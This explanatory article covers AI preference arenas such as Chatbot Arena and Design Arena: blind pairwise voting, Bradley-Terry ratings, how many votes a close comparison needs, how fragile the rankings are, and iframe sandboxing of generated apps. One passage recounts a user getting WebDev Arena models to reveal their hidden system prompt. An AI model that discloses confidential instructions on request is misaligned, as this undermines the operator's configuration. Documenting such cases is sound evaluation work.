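# Pairwise preference arenas for AI outputs and their design pitfalls

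## What is a pairwise preference arena, and why compare instead of score?

A pairwise preference arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people to choose between their outputs. A visitor types a request, two models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response without knowing which models they are. The best-known site of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. It started with chat answers, but arenas now also collect votes on artefacts, meaning outputs that people view, play or use, such as websites, games, images and songs.

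Each comparison is called a battle. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the process. Suppose a visitor wants a browser game in which a frog crosses a road. The visitor types the request, and the site picks two models, sends the request to both, and shows the two results without the models' names. The visitor then inspects the results, which for a game should mean playing both. A visitor who can't decide may send a follow-up ("make the cars faster"), and the same two models respond again. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes. It then draws a new pair for the next request, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

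Voters have four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The recorded outcome is called a preference label, and a vote that names a winner is called a decisive vote. Other arenas offer finer choices. NVIDIA's arena tool, for example, lets annotators prefer one output strongly or mildly, or skip the match. How often people declare a tie seems to depend partly on temperament. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator never declared a tie while another did so in about a quarter of comparisons, and the annotators who declared ties most often agreed least with the group.

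Voting is optional. In a 2025 post, LMArena, as the company was then called, told visitors that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. The labels therefore come from people who wanted to vote, on requests they chose themselves.

### Why the models are anonymous and the site picks them

Arena keeps models anonymous during voting to prevent bias, according to its *FAQ*. Someone who knows that one of the frog games came from a famous laboratory may forgive its faults, or look harder for them. Votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, and neither do votes from the site's "Side by Side" mode, in which visitors choose two named models. Models sometimes reveal their identity by mentioning their own name or maker. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the site, describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing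 words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

The arena also picks the models at random, so voters have no say in which ones compete. If voters chose, a model popular with programmers would face mostly programming requests, and its record would partly reflect who its fans are.

An arena picks pairs at random, but some pairs can be more likely than others. *Chatbot Arena*, the launch announcement by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), explained that in the first week the Berkeley team matched models it expected to be close, then switched to even odds for all pairs. By the time of the research paper, the site was again favouring close pairs, because a vote is more informative when the result is hard to predict. In 2025 LMArena said that it showed new and top-rated models more often, partly to gather data on the new models quickly and partly because visitors wanted to try the best ones. The ranking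 method can correct for uneven odds as long as those odds are known.

### Why ask for a comparison

The alternative is to show one game and ask for a mark out of five. Chiang and colleagues rejected this kind of scoring because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading standard.

Annotators can use the same scale so differently that their scores are hardly comparable. In the aesthetic study, annotators also scored items one at a time from 1 to 5. The most severe annotator gave an average score of 2.30, and the most generous gave 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

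A comparison avoids this problem because one person judges both outputs. A harsh judge is harsh to both, so the harshness cancels. The difficulty of the request also cancels, which matters on a site where visitors write their own requests. A researcher with a fixed panel could estimate each person's severity and subtract it, but an open arena has little chance of doing so because most visitors rate too few outputs. The research paper's data set held about 243,000 conversations from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three per person.

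The idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which dealt with qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which he called a discriminal process. This reaction varies from one occasion to the next, so a specimen that is better on the whole may still sometimes lose a comparison. How often it loses indicates how far apart the two specimens are on the observer's inner scale. If A beats B 95% of the time, they must be far apart, and if A wins 55% of the time, they must be close together.

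In the simplest version of the law, the reactions to each specimen follow a bell curve, all the curves have the same spread σ, and reactions to different specimens are independent. The distance between A and B is then

S(A) − S(B) = z × σ√2

where z is the point on the standard bell curve below which the proportion of A's wins falls. Take σ√2 as the unit of length. If A beats B in 69% of comparisons, z is about 0.5, so A sits half a unit above B. If B also beats C in 69%, then A should sit a full unit above C and beat it about 84% of the time. An experimenter can go and check. If A in fact beats C only 60% of the time, a single line from worse to better does not describe these judgements.

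That check makes the method more than a tally of opinions. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but stressed that the law comes with formal tests of internal consistency. Today's arenas mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of this law with a slightly different curve.

### How much more reliable are comparisons?

Annotators agree somewhat more when they compare outputs than when they score them, but not always. In the aesthetic study, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's (where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. The improvement is modest, and the ranges overlap. Annotators also still had personal habits when comparing, with some choosing option A 53% of the time and others up to 70%.

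*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found, in a study of only eight people, that participants worked faster and agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them directly. Results for translation are more mixed. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared side-by-side judging with a standard method in which annotators mark the errors in one translation at a time. Seeing two translations together raised agreement when they came from the two best systems. For other pairs of systems, the better method depended on the language.

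*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual view that preferences give a stronger and steadier signal than ratings, but notes that Dsouza and Kovatchev had recently found the two about equally reliable. Both could be right, since a small, trained panel with clear instructions may avoid most of the trouble with scores. In an arena, the judges are anonymous visitors who vote a few times and leave, so nobody can calibrate them. That is a stronger reason to use comparisons there than any general superiority of preferences.

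### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison ranks two outputs but doesn't show whether either is good. If one frog game crashes after ten seconds and the other after twenty, the second can win, and the label is the same as if both games were excellent. Rankings built from these comparisons have the same limitation. Chiang and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every model's strength in the Bradley-Terry model changes none of the predictions, so the scale has no fixed zero and no score that means "good enough to use".

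The "both are bad" button only partly solves this problem. Voters can use it to show that neither output met their standard, but standards vary, so harsh judges will use it more often than lenient ones, just as they would give lower scores. A developer who needs to know whether a generated shop can take an order has to test that separately or ask for a score as well.

A bare vote also carries no reason. The winner may have had better controls or a nicer shade of green.

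### From a student project to a company

The launch announcement of 3 May 2023 ranked nine open models using about 4,700 votes that the team had collected in roughly a week. Vicuna-13B, which the same team had trained, ranked first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, including the leading commercial ones, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

The project later took the name LMArena and in 2025 announced that it would become a company. In early 2026 it dropped the "LM", for language model, because it had long since moved beyond text, and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In *$100M in eight months*, from around the end of June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. These are the company's own counts, and they work out to about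 one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because many people just chat with a model in a mode that has no voting.

### What the voter has to do

In the research paper's data, the average answer was 269 tokens, or around 200 words, so a voter could read both answers in a couple of minutes. Much of what arenas now collect takes longer to judge. Arena invites visitors on its front page to make landing pages, dashboards, playable games, online shops and full-stack apps (programs with a working server and database). Design Arena, a rival site, covered slides, logos, 3D objects, mobile apps, video and synthetic speech by August 2026, according to Sacra's *design arena*, a profile for investors.

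| Artefact | What the voter must do before a vote means much | What a glance misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | Read both to the end and check the claims that matter | A false statement in fluent prose |
| Code completion | Read the new lines within the surrounding file, then run them | Code that fails on unusual input |
| Website or game | Click the buttons, fill in the forms, play past the first screen | Dead links, a level with no way out |
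| Image or video | Compare the image with the request in detail; watch the whole clip | An object that changes shape halfway through |
| Music | Listen to both tracks, one after the other | A song that falls apart after the first verse |
| Data-analysis report | Read the findings and trace the main figures back to the data | A handsome chart of the wrong column |

Chat answers are easy to compare because the voter can see all of the text on the page. A website's first screen is visible at once, but most of its faults appear only when the voter clicks through it. Voters can't judge music at a glance. Two three-minute songs take six minutes to hear, and the voter has to compare the second with a memory of the first. A report may take an hour and some expertise to judge.

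A strong first impression can distract voters from an output's other qualities. In their review of image and video models, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations often overstate progress because they favour how a picture looks over whether its structure, continuity over time, and physical causes and effects are coherent. Their criticism covers evaluation in general, including automatic measures, but a voter who watches two seconds of a clip makes the same mistake.

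### What happens to the labels

Arenas publish their results as a public ranking. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall board with a rating of 1527, and the newly listed Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place with 1513. On Arena's scale, this 14-point lead means that Carbon would win about 52 of every 100 decisive battles against Neon. The Chinese news site cautioned that the ratings reflect what users like, not absolute ability, and that ratings from different boards are not comparable.

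Developers have also used battles to test models before release since March 2024, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Visitors sometimes see an odd codename, which usually belongs to an unreleased model or to one of several versions a company is choosing between. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* reported that the site had run more than 300 of these tests by April 2025. Only models that the public can use are ranked, so much of the voting informs a company's private decision and never appears in the ranking under that codename.

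The labels can also train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer uses many preference labels to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred output a higher score, and then trains another model to produce outputs that score well. De Langis and colleagues describe preference labels as central to this method. The labels can also train other kinds of judge. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, and the researchers used the results to train a model that writes a marking scheme for each new question.

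Arena shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers to help them improve their models, so the same vote can affect both a ranking and a later model. If many voters choose the frog game with the prettier title screen without starting to play, a reward model fitted to their votes will give high scores to pretty title screens.

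## How do votes become a ranking, and how many are needed?

A vote records who won a single battle. To turn many votes into a ranking, most arenas use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one number for its strength. The chance that A beats B then depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

Here θA and θB are the two strengths, and e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so gaps add up. If A is 0.5 ahead of B and B is 0.5 ahead of C, A must be 1 ahead of C.

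Nobody can observe these strengths, so the arena estimates them from the votes. Take any guess at the strengths of all the models. The formula gives a probability for each vote that visitors actually cast, and multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record under that guess. The arena's software searches for the strengths that make the likelihood as large as possible. It works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term for each decisive vote:

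log-likelihood = Σ log P(winner beats loser)

With only two models, the software chooses strengths that reproduce the observed win rate. With a hundred, it looks for the strengths that best fit all the pairs at once, so a model's strength also depends on how its opponents did against everyone else. This lets an arena rank two models that have never been compared directly.

Published ratings are these strengths on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess:

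rating = (400 / ln 10) × θ + constant

One unit of strength is worth about 174 points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. The constant is arbitrary.

The formula doesn't account for ties. In *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*, Chiang, Li and colleagues (2023) explained that the site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls ratings together. If A beats B 600 times and loses 400 times, A leads by about 70 points. If the two also tie 500 times, A has the equivalent of 850 wins in 1,500 battles, and its lead shrinks to about 47 points.

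That is reasonable if a tie means the models are equally good. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that ties were about 1.37 times as common on very easy requests and 1.35 times as common on highly objective ones. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the tie mostly reflects how easy the question is.

### Why arenas fit all the votes at once

Chatbot Arena first used the Elo system as chess players do, changing two ratings after every game. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, give the rule:

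new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K sets the step size.

But the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B then gains more than 16 points for beating a higher-rated model, so it finishes about 3 points ahead. The final ratings are swapped if B wins first.

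Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. This is acceptable in chess because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. Most AI models don't change, and an arena has the full record of votes. Chiang, Li and colleagues first averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which gives the same ratings in any order. The ranking hardly changed, but the confidence intervals, which had been too wide, became more accurate.

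Companies can change a hosted model without notice, which would break the assumption that its strength is fixed. During the switch, the Chatbot Arena team therefore separated two versions of GPT-4 it had previously treated as one. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, although a change in the site's visitors might explain part of the gap.

### How uncertain is a rating?

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 decisive votes against B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so A's rating lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If the votes are independent, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 57% to 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 49 to 93 points.

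With 100 votes and the same 60% win rate, the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, or from 3 to 144 points. A might be barely better than B or might win more than two battles in three. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so ten times as many votes make it only about three times narrower. Even 10,000 votes would leave a range of 64 to 77 points.

A leaderboard needs a confidence interval for every model's rating. Chatbot Arena used to estimate these by resampling: it drew a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, refitted the ratings, and repeated this many times to see how much the ratings varied. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it switched in July 2025 to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. The company has also released its ranking code, described in LMArena's *arena rank*, so outsiders can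 run it on the company's published votes.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues proposed setting a model's rank to one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which votes the arena happened to collect. If most visitors judge a frog game by its first screen, more votes will measure the appeal of first screens more precisely without correcting that bias.

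### How the site chooses pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a vote between two closely matched systems gives more information about the gap between their scores than a vote between mismatched ones. The information per vote is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first system wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the first system wins nine times in ten.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues designed an adaptive rule that chooses a pair more often the more one extra vote would narrow that pair's interval. The 11th vote on a pair narrows its interval over 900 times as much as the 1,001st. The rule therefore favours pairs with few votes and pairs whose results are hard to predict.

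Arena's stated policy is now simpler. According to its April 2026 policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, most public models are equally likely to appear, while new and leading models appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

Arena shows some models more often than others, which has drawn complaints about fairness, but it corrects for the effect on ratings by giving less weight to votes on common pairs. If the site shows A against B ten times as often as A against C, each vote between A and B counts a tenth as much. This weighting would be unnecessary if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, because any mix of pairs would give the same ratings with enough votes. It makes the ratings somewhat less precise, since a few heavily weighted votes can move a rating. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, the intervals widened and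 more models shared a rank.

Inclusion Arena, which collects votes inside two working apps, uses placement matches for new models. A new model first faces the middle-ranked model. Depending on the result, its next opponent comes from the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. With 49 models, about six rounds give it a rough position. After that, it mostly faces models with similar ratings.

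A new source of votes can bring new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the fit estimates the bias and keeps it out of the ratings. Style control handles length and formatting in the same way.

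### TrueSkill and Glicko-2

Two other rating systems update the uncertainty along with the rating. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match Xbox players, describes each player's skill with a bell curve. Its centre is the current estimate, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising result moves a wide curve much more than a narrow one. Wang and colleagues consider TrueSkill useful when data are sparse or when teams compete.

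Glicko-2 keeps three numbers for each player: a rating, a deviation that measures the rating's uncertainty, and a volatility that measures how erratic the player's results are. NVIDIA's *Arena* annotation tool uses this system. Every model starts with a rating of 1500, and each vote updates all three numbers. A strong preference counts as a full win, a mild one as 0.75 of a win, and a tie as 0.5. A "both bad" vote lowers both models' ratings, an outcome the basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include.

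Both systems suit a running competition in which players change and newcomers need a quick provisional rating. Like Elo, they normally process games in sequence, so the order can affect the result. This is a weakness when rating fixed AI models, and an arena that keeps all its votes has little reason to accept it.

### Design Arena's tournaments

Design Arena gets several votes from each visitor by running a small tournament, described in its *Methodology*. Four models respond to the same request. The visitor compares A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. Two models now have one win and one loss each, so the visitor compares those two in a fifth vote. This ranks all four models, though the top and bottom models are never compared directly.

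The site feeds all five votes into a Bradley-Terry fit with equal weight. But five votes from one session carry less information than five votes from five different people, because the same person is judging the same four artefacts. Suppose model A happens to produce an unusually good frog game, which wins its first battle, advances to the next and wins again. The fit counts two wins, although A produced only one good game. Matching winners with winners would do no harm if each battle used fresh outputs, since the fit accounts for the opponent's strength.

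Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for votes that resemble one another. A group of n votes is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between votes in the group. A model plays two or three battles in each Design Arena session. If ρ were 0.2, to pick a figure for illustration, three votes would be worth about 2.1 independent ones. An arena can allow for this when it computes intervals by resampling whole sessions instead of single votes.

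Design Arena typically marks a model as preliminary until it has 200 comparisons. Even if all 200 were independent and the opponents' strengths were known exactly, the rating of a model that wins half its battles would be uncertain by nearly 50 points each way.

### How many votes does a close comparison need?

Lee starts from the preference margin, δ, which is the difference between a model's win rate and 50%. A model that wins 56% of decisive votes has a margin of 0.06. The number of decisive votes needed to detect a margin is about

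n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equal models to 5%. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Win rate | Lead in rating points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 66 |
| 60% | 70 | 263 |
| 56% | 42 | 731 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,052 |
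| 52% | 14 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 7 | 26,300 |

The 52% row matches the 14-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Confirming that lead from direct battles alone would take about 6,500 decisive votes, although battles against shared opponents also help.

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, and Lee concludes that such pairs need at least 500 votes. This is slightly imprecise, because 506 votes are needed at the median margin of those six pairs, while a pair at exactly 0.10 needs only 263.

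Most of the 34 pairs were easy to separate. The median margin across all of them was 0.32, which takes 26 votes to detect. Close comparisons were more common in BigCodeArena, a platform that shows voters what happens when generated code runs. There, 41% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less.

Lee also argues, partly on mathematical grounds, that the choice of prompts matters more than the number of votes. If two models differ about equally across all kinds of request, no way of distributing the votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of requests. Concentrating votes helps only when a few kinds of request reveal most of the difference.

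The other part is a comparison with MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee thinks this is why curated questions make differences easier to detect.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In Lee's own figures, the median margin on MT-Bench was 0.285, smaller than Chatbot Arena's 0.321. People rarely submit the same prompt to Chatbot Arena twice, so most prompts have a single vote, which isn't enough to tell whether the prompt or the voter was unusual. Some of the extra variation probably comes from having only one vote per prompt.

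If both models handle a request perfectly, more votes on it won't show which is better. A request for a frog game with moving logs and a high-score table will separate two coding models better than a request for a blank page with a title. But if the arena chooses the prompts, the ranking no longer measures how well models handle the requests visitors would have made.

### When two votes decide first place

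Removing a few votes can change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes that would have this effect. Because there are too many combinations to try them all, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check that the order had changed.

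| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were both losses by second-place GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved into first. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes a rating more when the result is further from the predicted one. A strong model's rating rises very little when it beats a weak model but falls a lot when it loses to one.

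This is a worst case, in which someone picks out exactly the votes that matter. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result does show that the top two models were practically tied, so their order meant little. The same thing happens in basketball, where the results of the games are not in dispute.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. Ranks that take confidence intervals into account help but don't fully solve the problem. In some arenas, a model alone in first place under such a ranking lost that position after the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

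A developer choosing between models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard should therefore treat them as equal and decide based on price, speed or their own tests.

### Is one number per model enough?

Because rating gaps add up in the Bradley-Terry model, the results of A against B and B against C determine the odds of A against C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that it worked well for unrelated models but not for related ones. Based on their results against the same opponents, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 cast.

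The researchers express this as a multiplier on the gap between two models' strengths. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%.

Thurstone's law offers a possible explanation. Its simplest form treats a person's reactions to two outputs as independent, but two versions of a model share many traits. A voter who likes the tone of one will probably like the tone of the other, so the shared qualities cancel and the remaining differences decide the vote. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were more one-sided when the wording was more similar, but they couldn't establish the cause.

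Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce the error further. Votes comparing the versions with other models left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many were collected.

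The votes also varied more than independent votes should under the model. The variance was 1.71 times the expected amount in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in a smaller 2025 release. A rough correction using the 2024 figure would widen the earlier interval from 49 to 93 points to about 42 to 100.

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found some cycles in 33,000 early Chatbot Arena conversations, but its rankings mostly agreed with the Elo ratings. Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing cycles hardly improved statistical models' predictions of unseen votes.

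Xing (2026) used a broader test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If one number per model is enough to describe the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models must add up to zero. On Chatbot Arena, the sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain. This can happen without a true cycle, and it can still produce a wrong ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A beats B and C in about 60% of battles each, and B beats C in 88%. With 100 battles per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first because B has about 128 wins in total and A has about 120, even though A wins both its match-ups.

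Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences more easily than others, so a large but hidden difference can produce a nearly even vote. Bakshi and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. Limited attention should make votes between near-copies closer to even than predicted, but they found that these votes were further from even.

Giving each model a single strength also averages over voters who want different things. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last of 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. They also report that opposing votes on the same pair cancelled 72% of decisive votes, which is less striking than it sounds because a 64 to 36 split is enough to produce that figure.

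Some of the variation between languages is probably noise, because the researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. Still, random groups of votes produced much smaller differences between models, so language seems to matter. A developer who serves Arabic speakers would learn more from direct battles in Arabic between two or three candidates than from either the global ranking or a ranking of 52 models based on a few hundred Arabic votes.

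## How are generated websites and programs run and shown side by side?

An arena can show voters a chat answer much as the model wrote it, but generated websites and programs require more steps. Before voters can compare two generated games, for example, the arena has to tell the models what kind of code to write, install the code's dependencies, run the results and fit them into a browser window. Each step can affect which game looks better, so a rating for websites reflects both the model and the arena's setup.

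### One request through WebDev Arena

The Chatbot Arena team launched WebDev Arena in December 2024 to compare models on web apps. Arena reported over 80,000 votes and found that 15.3% of requests were for a website design, 12.1% for a game and 11.6% for a copy of an existing product, such as the forum Hacker News.

Suppose a visitor asked for the frog game. The site first added a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent to the model with the request. These instructions told the model to act as an expert in React, a popular library for building web interfaces, and promised a $1 million tip for good work. The model had to write in TypeScript (a stricter form of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages), style the page with Tailwind (a set of ready-made styles) and put everything in one file. The prompt also supplied a grey box with a dashed border to use wherever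 the page needed a placeholder picture.

These instructions could overrule the visitor's. In *WebDev Arena*, a blog post from the launch, the programmer Willison described starting a request with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript", but both models used React anyway. Willison then asked for a page that displayed the full system prompt, and both models built one showing the same text. Willison concluded that the site was really a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

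WebDev Arena also required the model to use structured output, which meant filling in a form with ten fixed fields. These included a plan, a title, a list of extra packages (ready-made code, such as an animation library), the command to install them and, last, the code itself. The site's software then installed the packages and put the code into a prepared project based on Next.js, a framework for React apps.

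WebDev Arena ran each app in a sandbox rented from E2B, which uses Firecracker, Amazon's software for running very small virtual machines. Each app had its own share of processor time, memory and network access, so an app stuck in an endless loop couldn't slow down the other. A machine took about 150 milliseconds to start. E2B's Tizkova argues in *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals* that speed matters because even small delays between the two outputs can distort the votes. The post quotes an Arena engineer as saying that more than 50,000 users started over 230,000 sandboxes.

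Finally, the visitor's browser loaded the two apps and displayed each in an iframe. Most of a frog game's code runs at this point, on the visitor's computer, so the arena needs two barriers. The virtual machine protects the arena's servers while they install and serve the app, and the iframe protects the visitor and the voting page.

### What Code Arena changed

WebDev Arena gave each model one attempt at one file, whereas a human developer would run the game, see the error message and fix the mistake. In November 2025 the company introduced Code Arena, where models can also work this way. They act as agents, choosing a series of steps and carrying them out with tools. Arena's launch post lists tools for creating, reading and editing files and for running commands. A model can write the frog game, try to build it, and correct the code if the build fails.

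The site logs each of these actions and stores snapshots of the project. It also saves every vote with the model's version, the response time and the environment the app ran in. Visitors can return to an old session or share an app through a link. If someone disputes a vote, the company can reopen the same two games. It can't reliably recreate them by repeating the battle, because a model given the same request again will usually write a different game.

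Code Arena started with an empty leaderboard instead of carrying over votes from WebDev Arena. The company reasoned that the two systems had different environments, scoring and assumptions, so mixing their votes would damage the data. There is also a statistical reason to keep the votes separate. A model that can test its own code is effectively a different competitor from the same model without testing, so a single rating can't describe both. Starting over meant a smaller data set at first, but by 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) counted 391,241 votes on 90 models for web development.

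In February 2026 Arena split the ranking into simple single-file HTML pages and React apps made of several files. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the next large step, Fullstack Code Arena, to 2 July. According to Arena's announcement, models can now build apps with databases and user accounts, run any command, and search the web for documentation. The frog game can now have a login and a shared high-score table, and a careful voter would have to log out and back in to check that the score was saved.

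### How a browser contains a stranger's page

An iframe displays one web page inside another, and many sites use them for maps, videos and adverts. An arena needs them because nobody has checked the code that the models write. If the arena pasted a frog game directly into its own page, the game's code could do anything the arena's code can, such as read the visitor's conversation or change what the voting buttons do.

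Browsers limit this danger with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the protocol, host name and port in its address. Under the HTML standard, pages with the same origin are assumed to trust each other, while pages with different origins are treated as potentially hostile (WHATWG, 2026). If a bank's page tries to read a charity's page, the browser blocks it and reports a security error. The policy also prevents the arena's page from seeing what a voter clicks inside a frame from another origin, unless the arena adds recording code to the app.

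A site can restrict a frame further by giving it the `sandbox` attribute, which is unrelated to the sandbox on the server. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, the bare attribute turns off scripts, forms, pop-ups and several other features, which the site can turn back on individually with keywords. A frog game needs at least `allow-scripts`, because the frog's movement is controlled by a script.

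The `allow-same-origin` keyword lets the framed page keep its real origin. Without it, the browser gives the page a unique "opaque" origin that matches no other page, not even one at the same address. Keeping the real origin is safe enough if the game comes from a separate domain. But if the game comes from the arena's own origin and can also run scripts, it can remove the sandbox attribute, reload itself and escape the restrictions. WHATWG therefore advises sites to serve potentially hostile pages from a dedicated domain.

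An arena should give each output its own host name, because two games on the same origin share the browser's storage. If both save a value called "highScore", the second game might show the voter a score from the first.

### How a working app can look broken

One of the frog games might save the player's best score in localStorage, a small store that the browser keeps for each origin. A page with an opaque origin can't use this store. In a discussion of a related storage feature, Bell (2017) noted that under the standards, browsers should refuse such calls. A browser test on Searchfox, a site for searching source code, checks that a frame without `allow-same-origin` gets a security error when it tries to use another kind of storage.

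If a game fails to save data in the arena and its code handles the error, it keeps running without saving. Otherwise it stops, and the voter sees a blank panel. A rival game with no save feature still works and wins, even though the first game might have been better on an ordinary website.

Other missing keywords cause different faults:

| Missing keyword | What the browser blocks | What the voter may see |
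|---|---|---|
| `allow-same-origin` | Browser storage | A blank panel, or progress that disappears |
| `allow-forms` | Submitting forms | A sign-up button that does nothing |
| `allow-modals` | Pop-up dialogs | No "Game over" message |
| `allow-popups` | New windows and tabs | A link that doesn't open |
| `allow-downloads` | Saving files | An export button that produces no file |
| `allow-pointer-lock` | Capturing the mouse | A 3D game in which the player can't look around |

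Each arena's settings determine which of these faults occur. For example, a code-preview tool on Hugging Face (not an arena) allows scripts, same-origin access and forms, so storage should work there, but dialogs, pop-ups and downloads won't.

JavaScript's three simple dialogs are especially difficult: `alert` shows a message, `confirm` asks the user to accept or cancel, and `prompt` asks for text. A test in web-platform-tests, a suite that browser makers share, expects a blocked dialog call to return "false" immediately, which for `confirm` is the same result as clicking Cancel. A voter who clicks "Delete this item" therefore sees nothing happen, although the program has handled a cancelled deletion as intended.

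Under the HTML standard, a sandboxed page can show these dialogs only if it has both `allow-modals` and `allow-same-origin` and shares an origin with the top-level page. WHATWG warns against this arrangement for hostile code, so an arena that follows the safety advice will lose dialogs in any browser that follows the standard.

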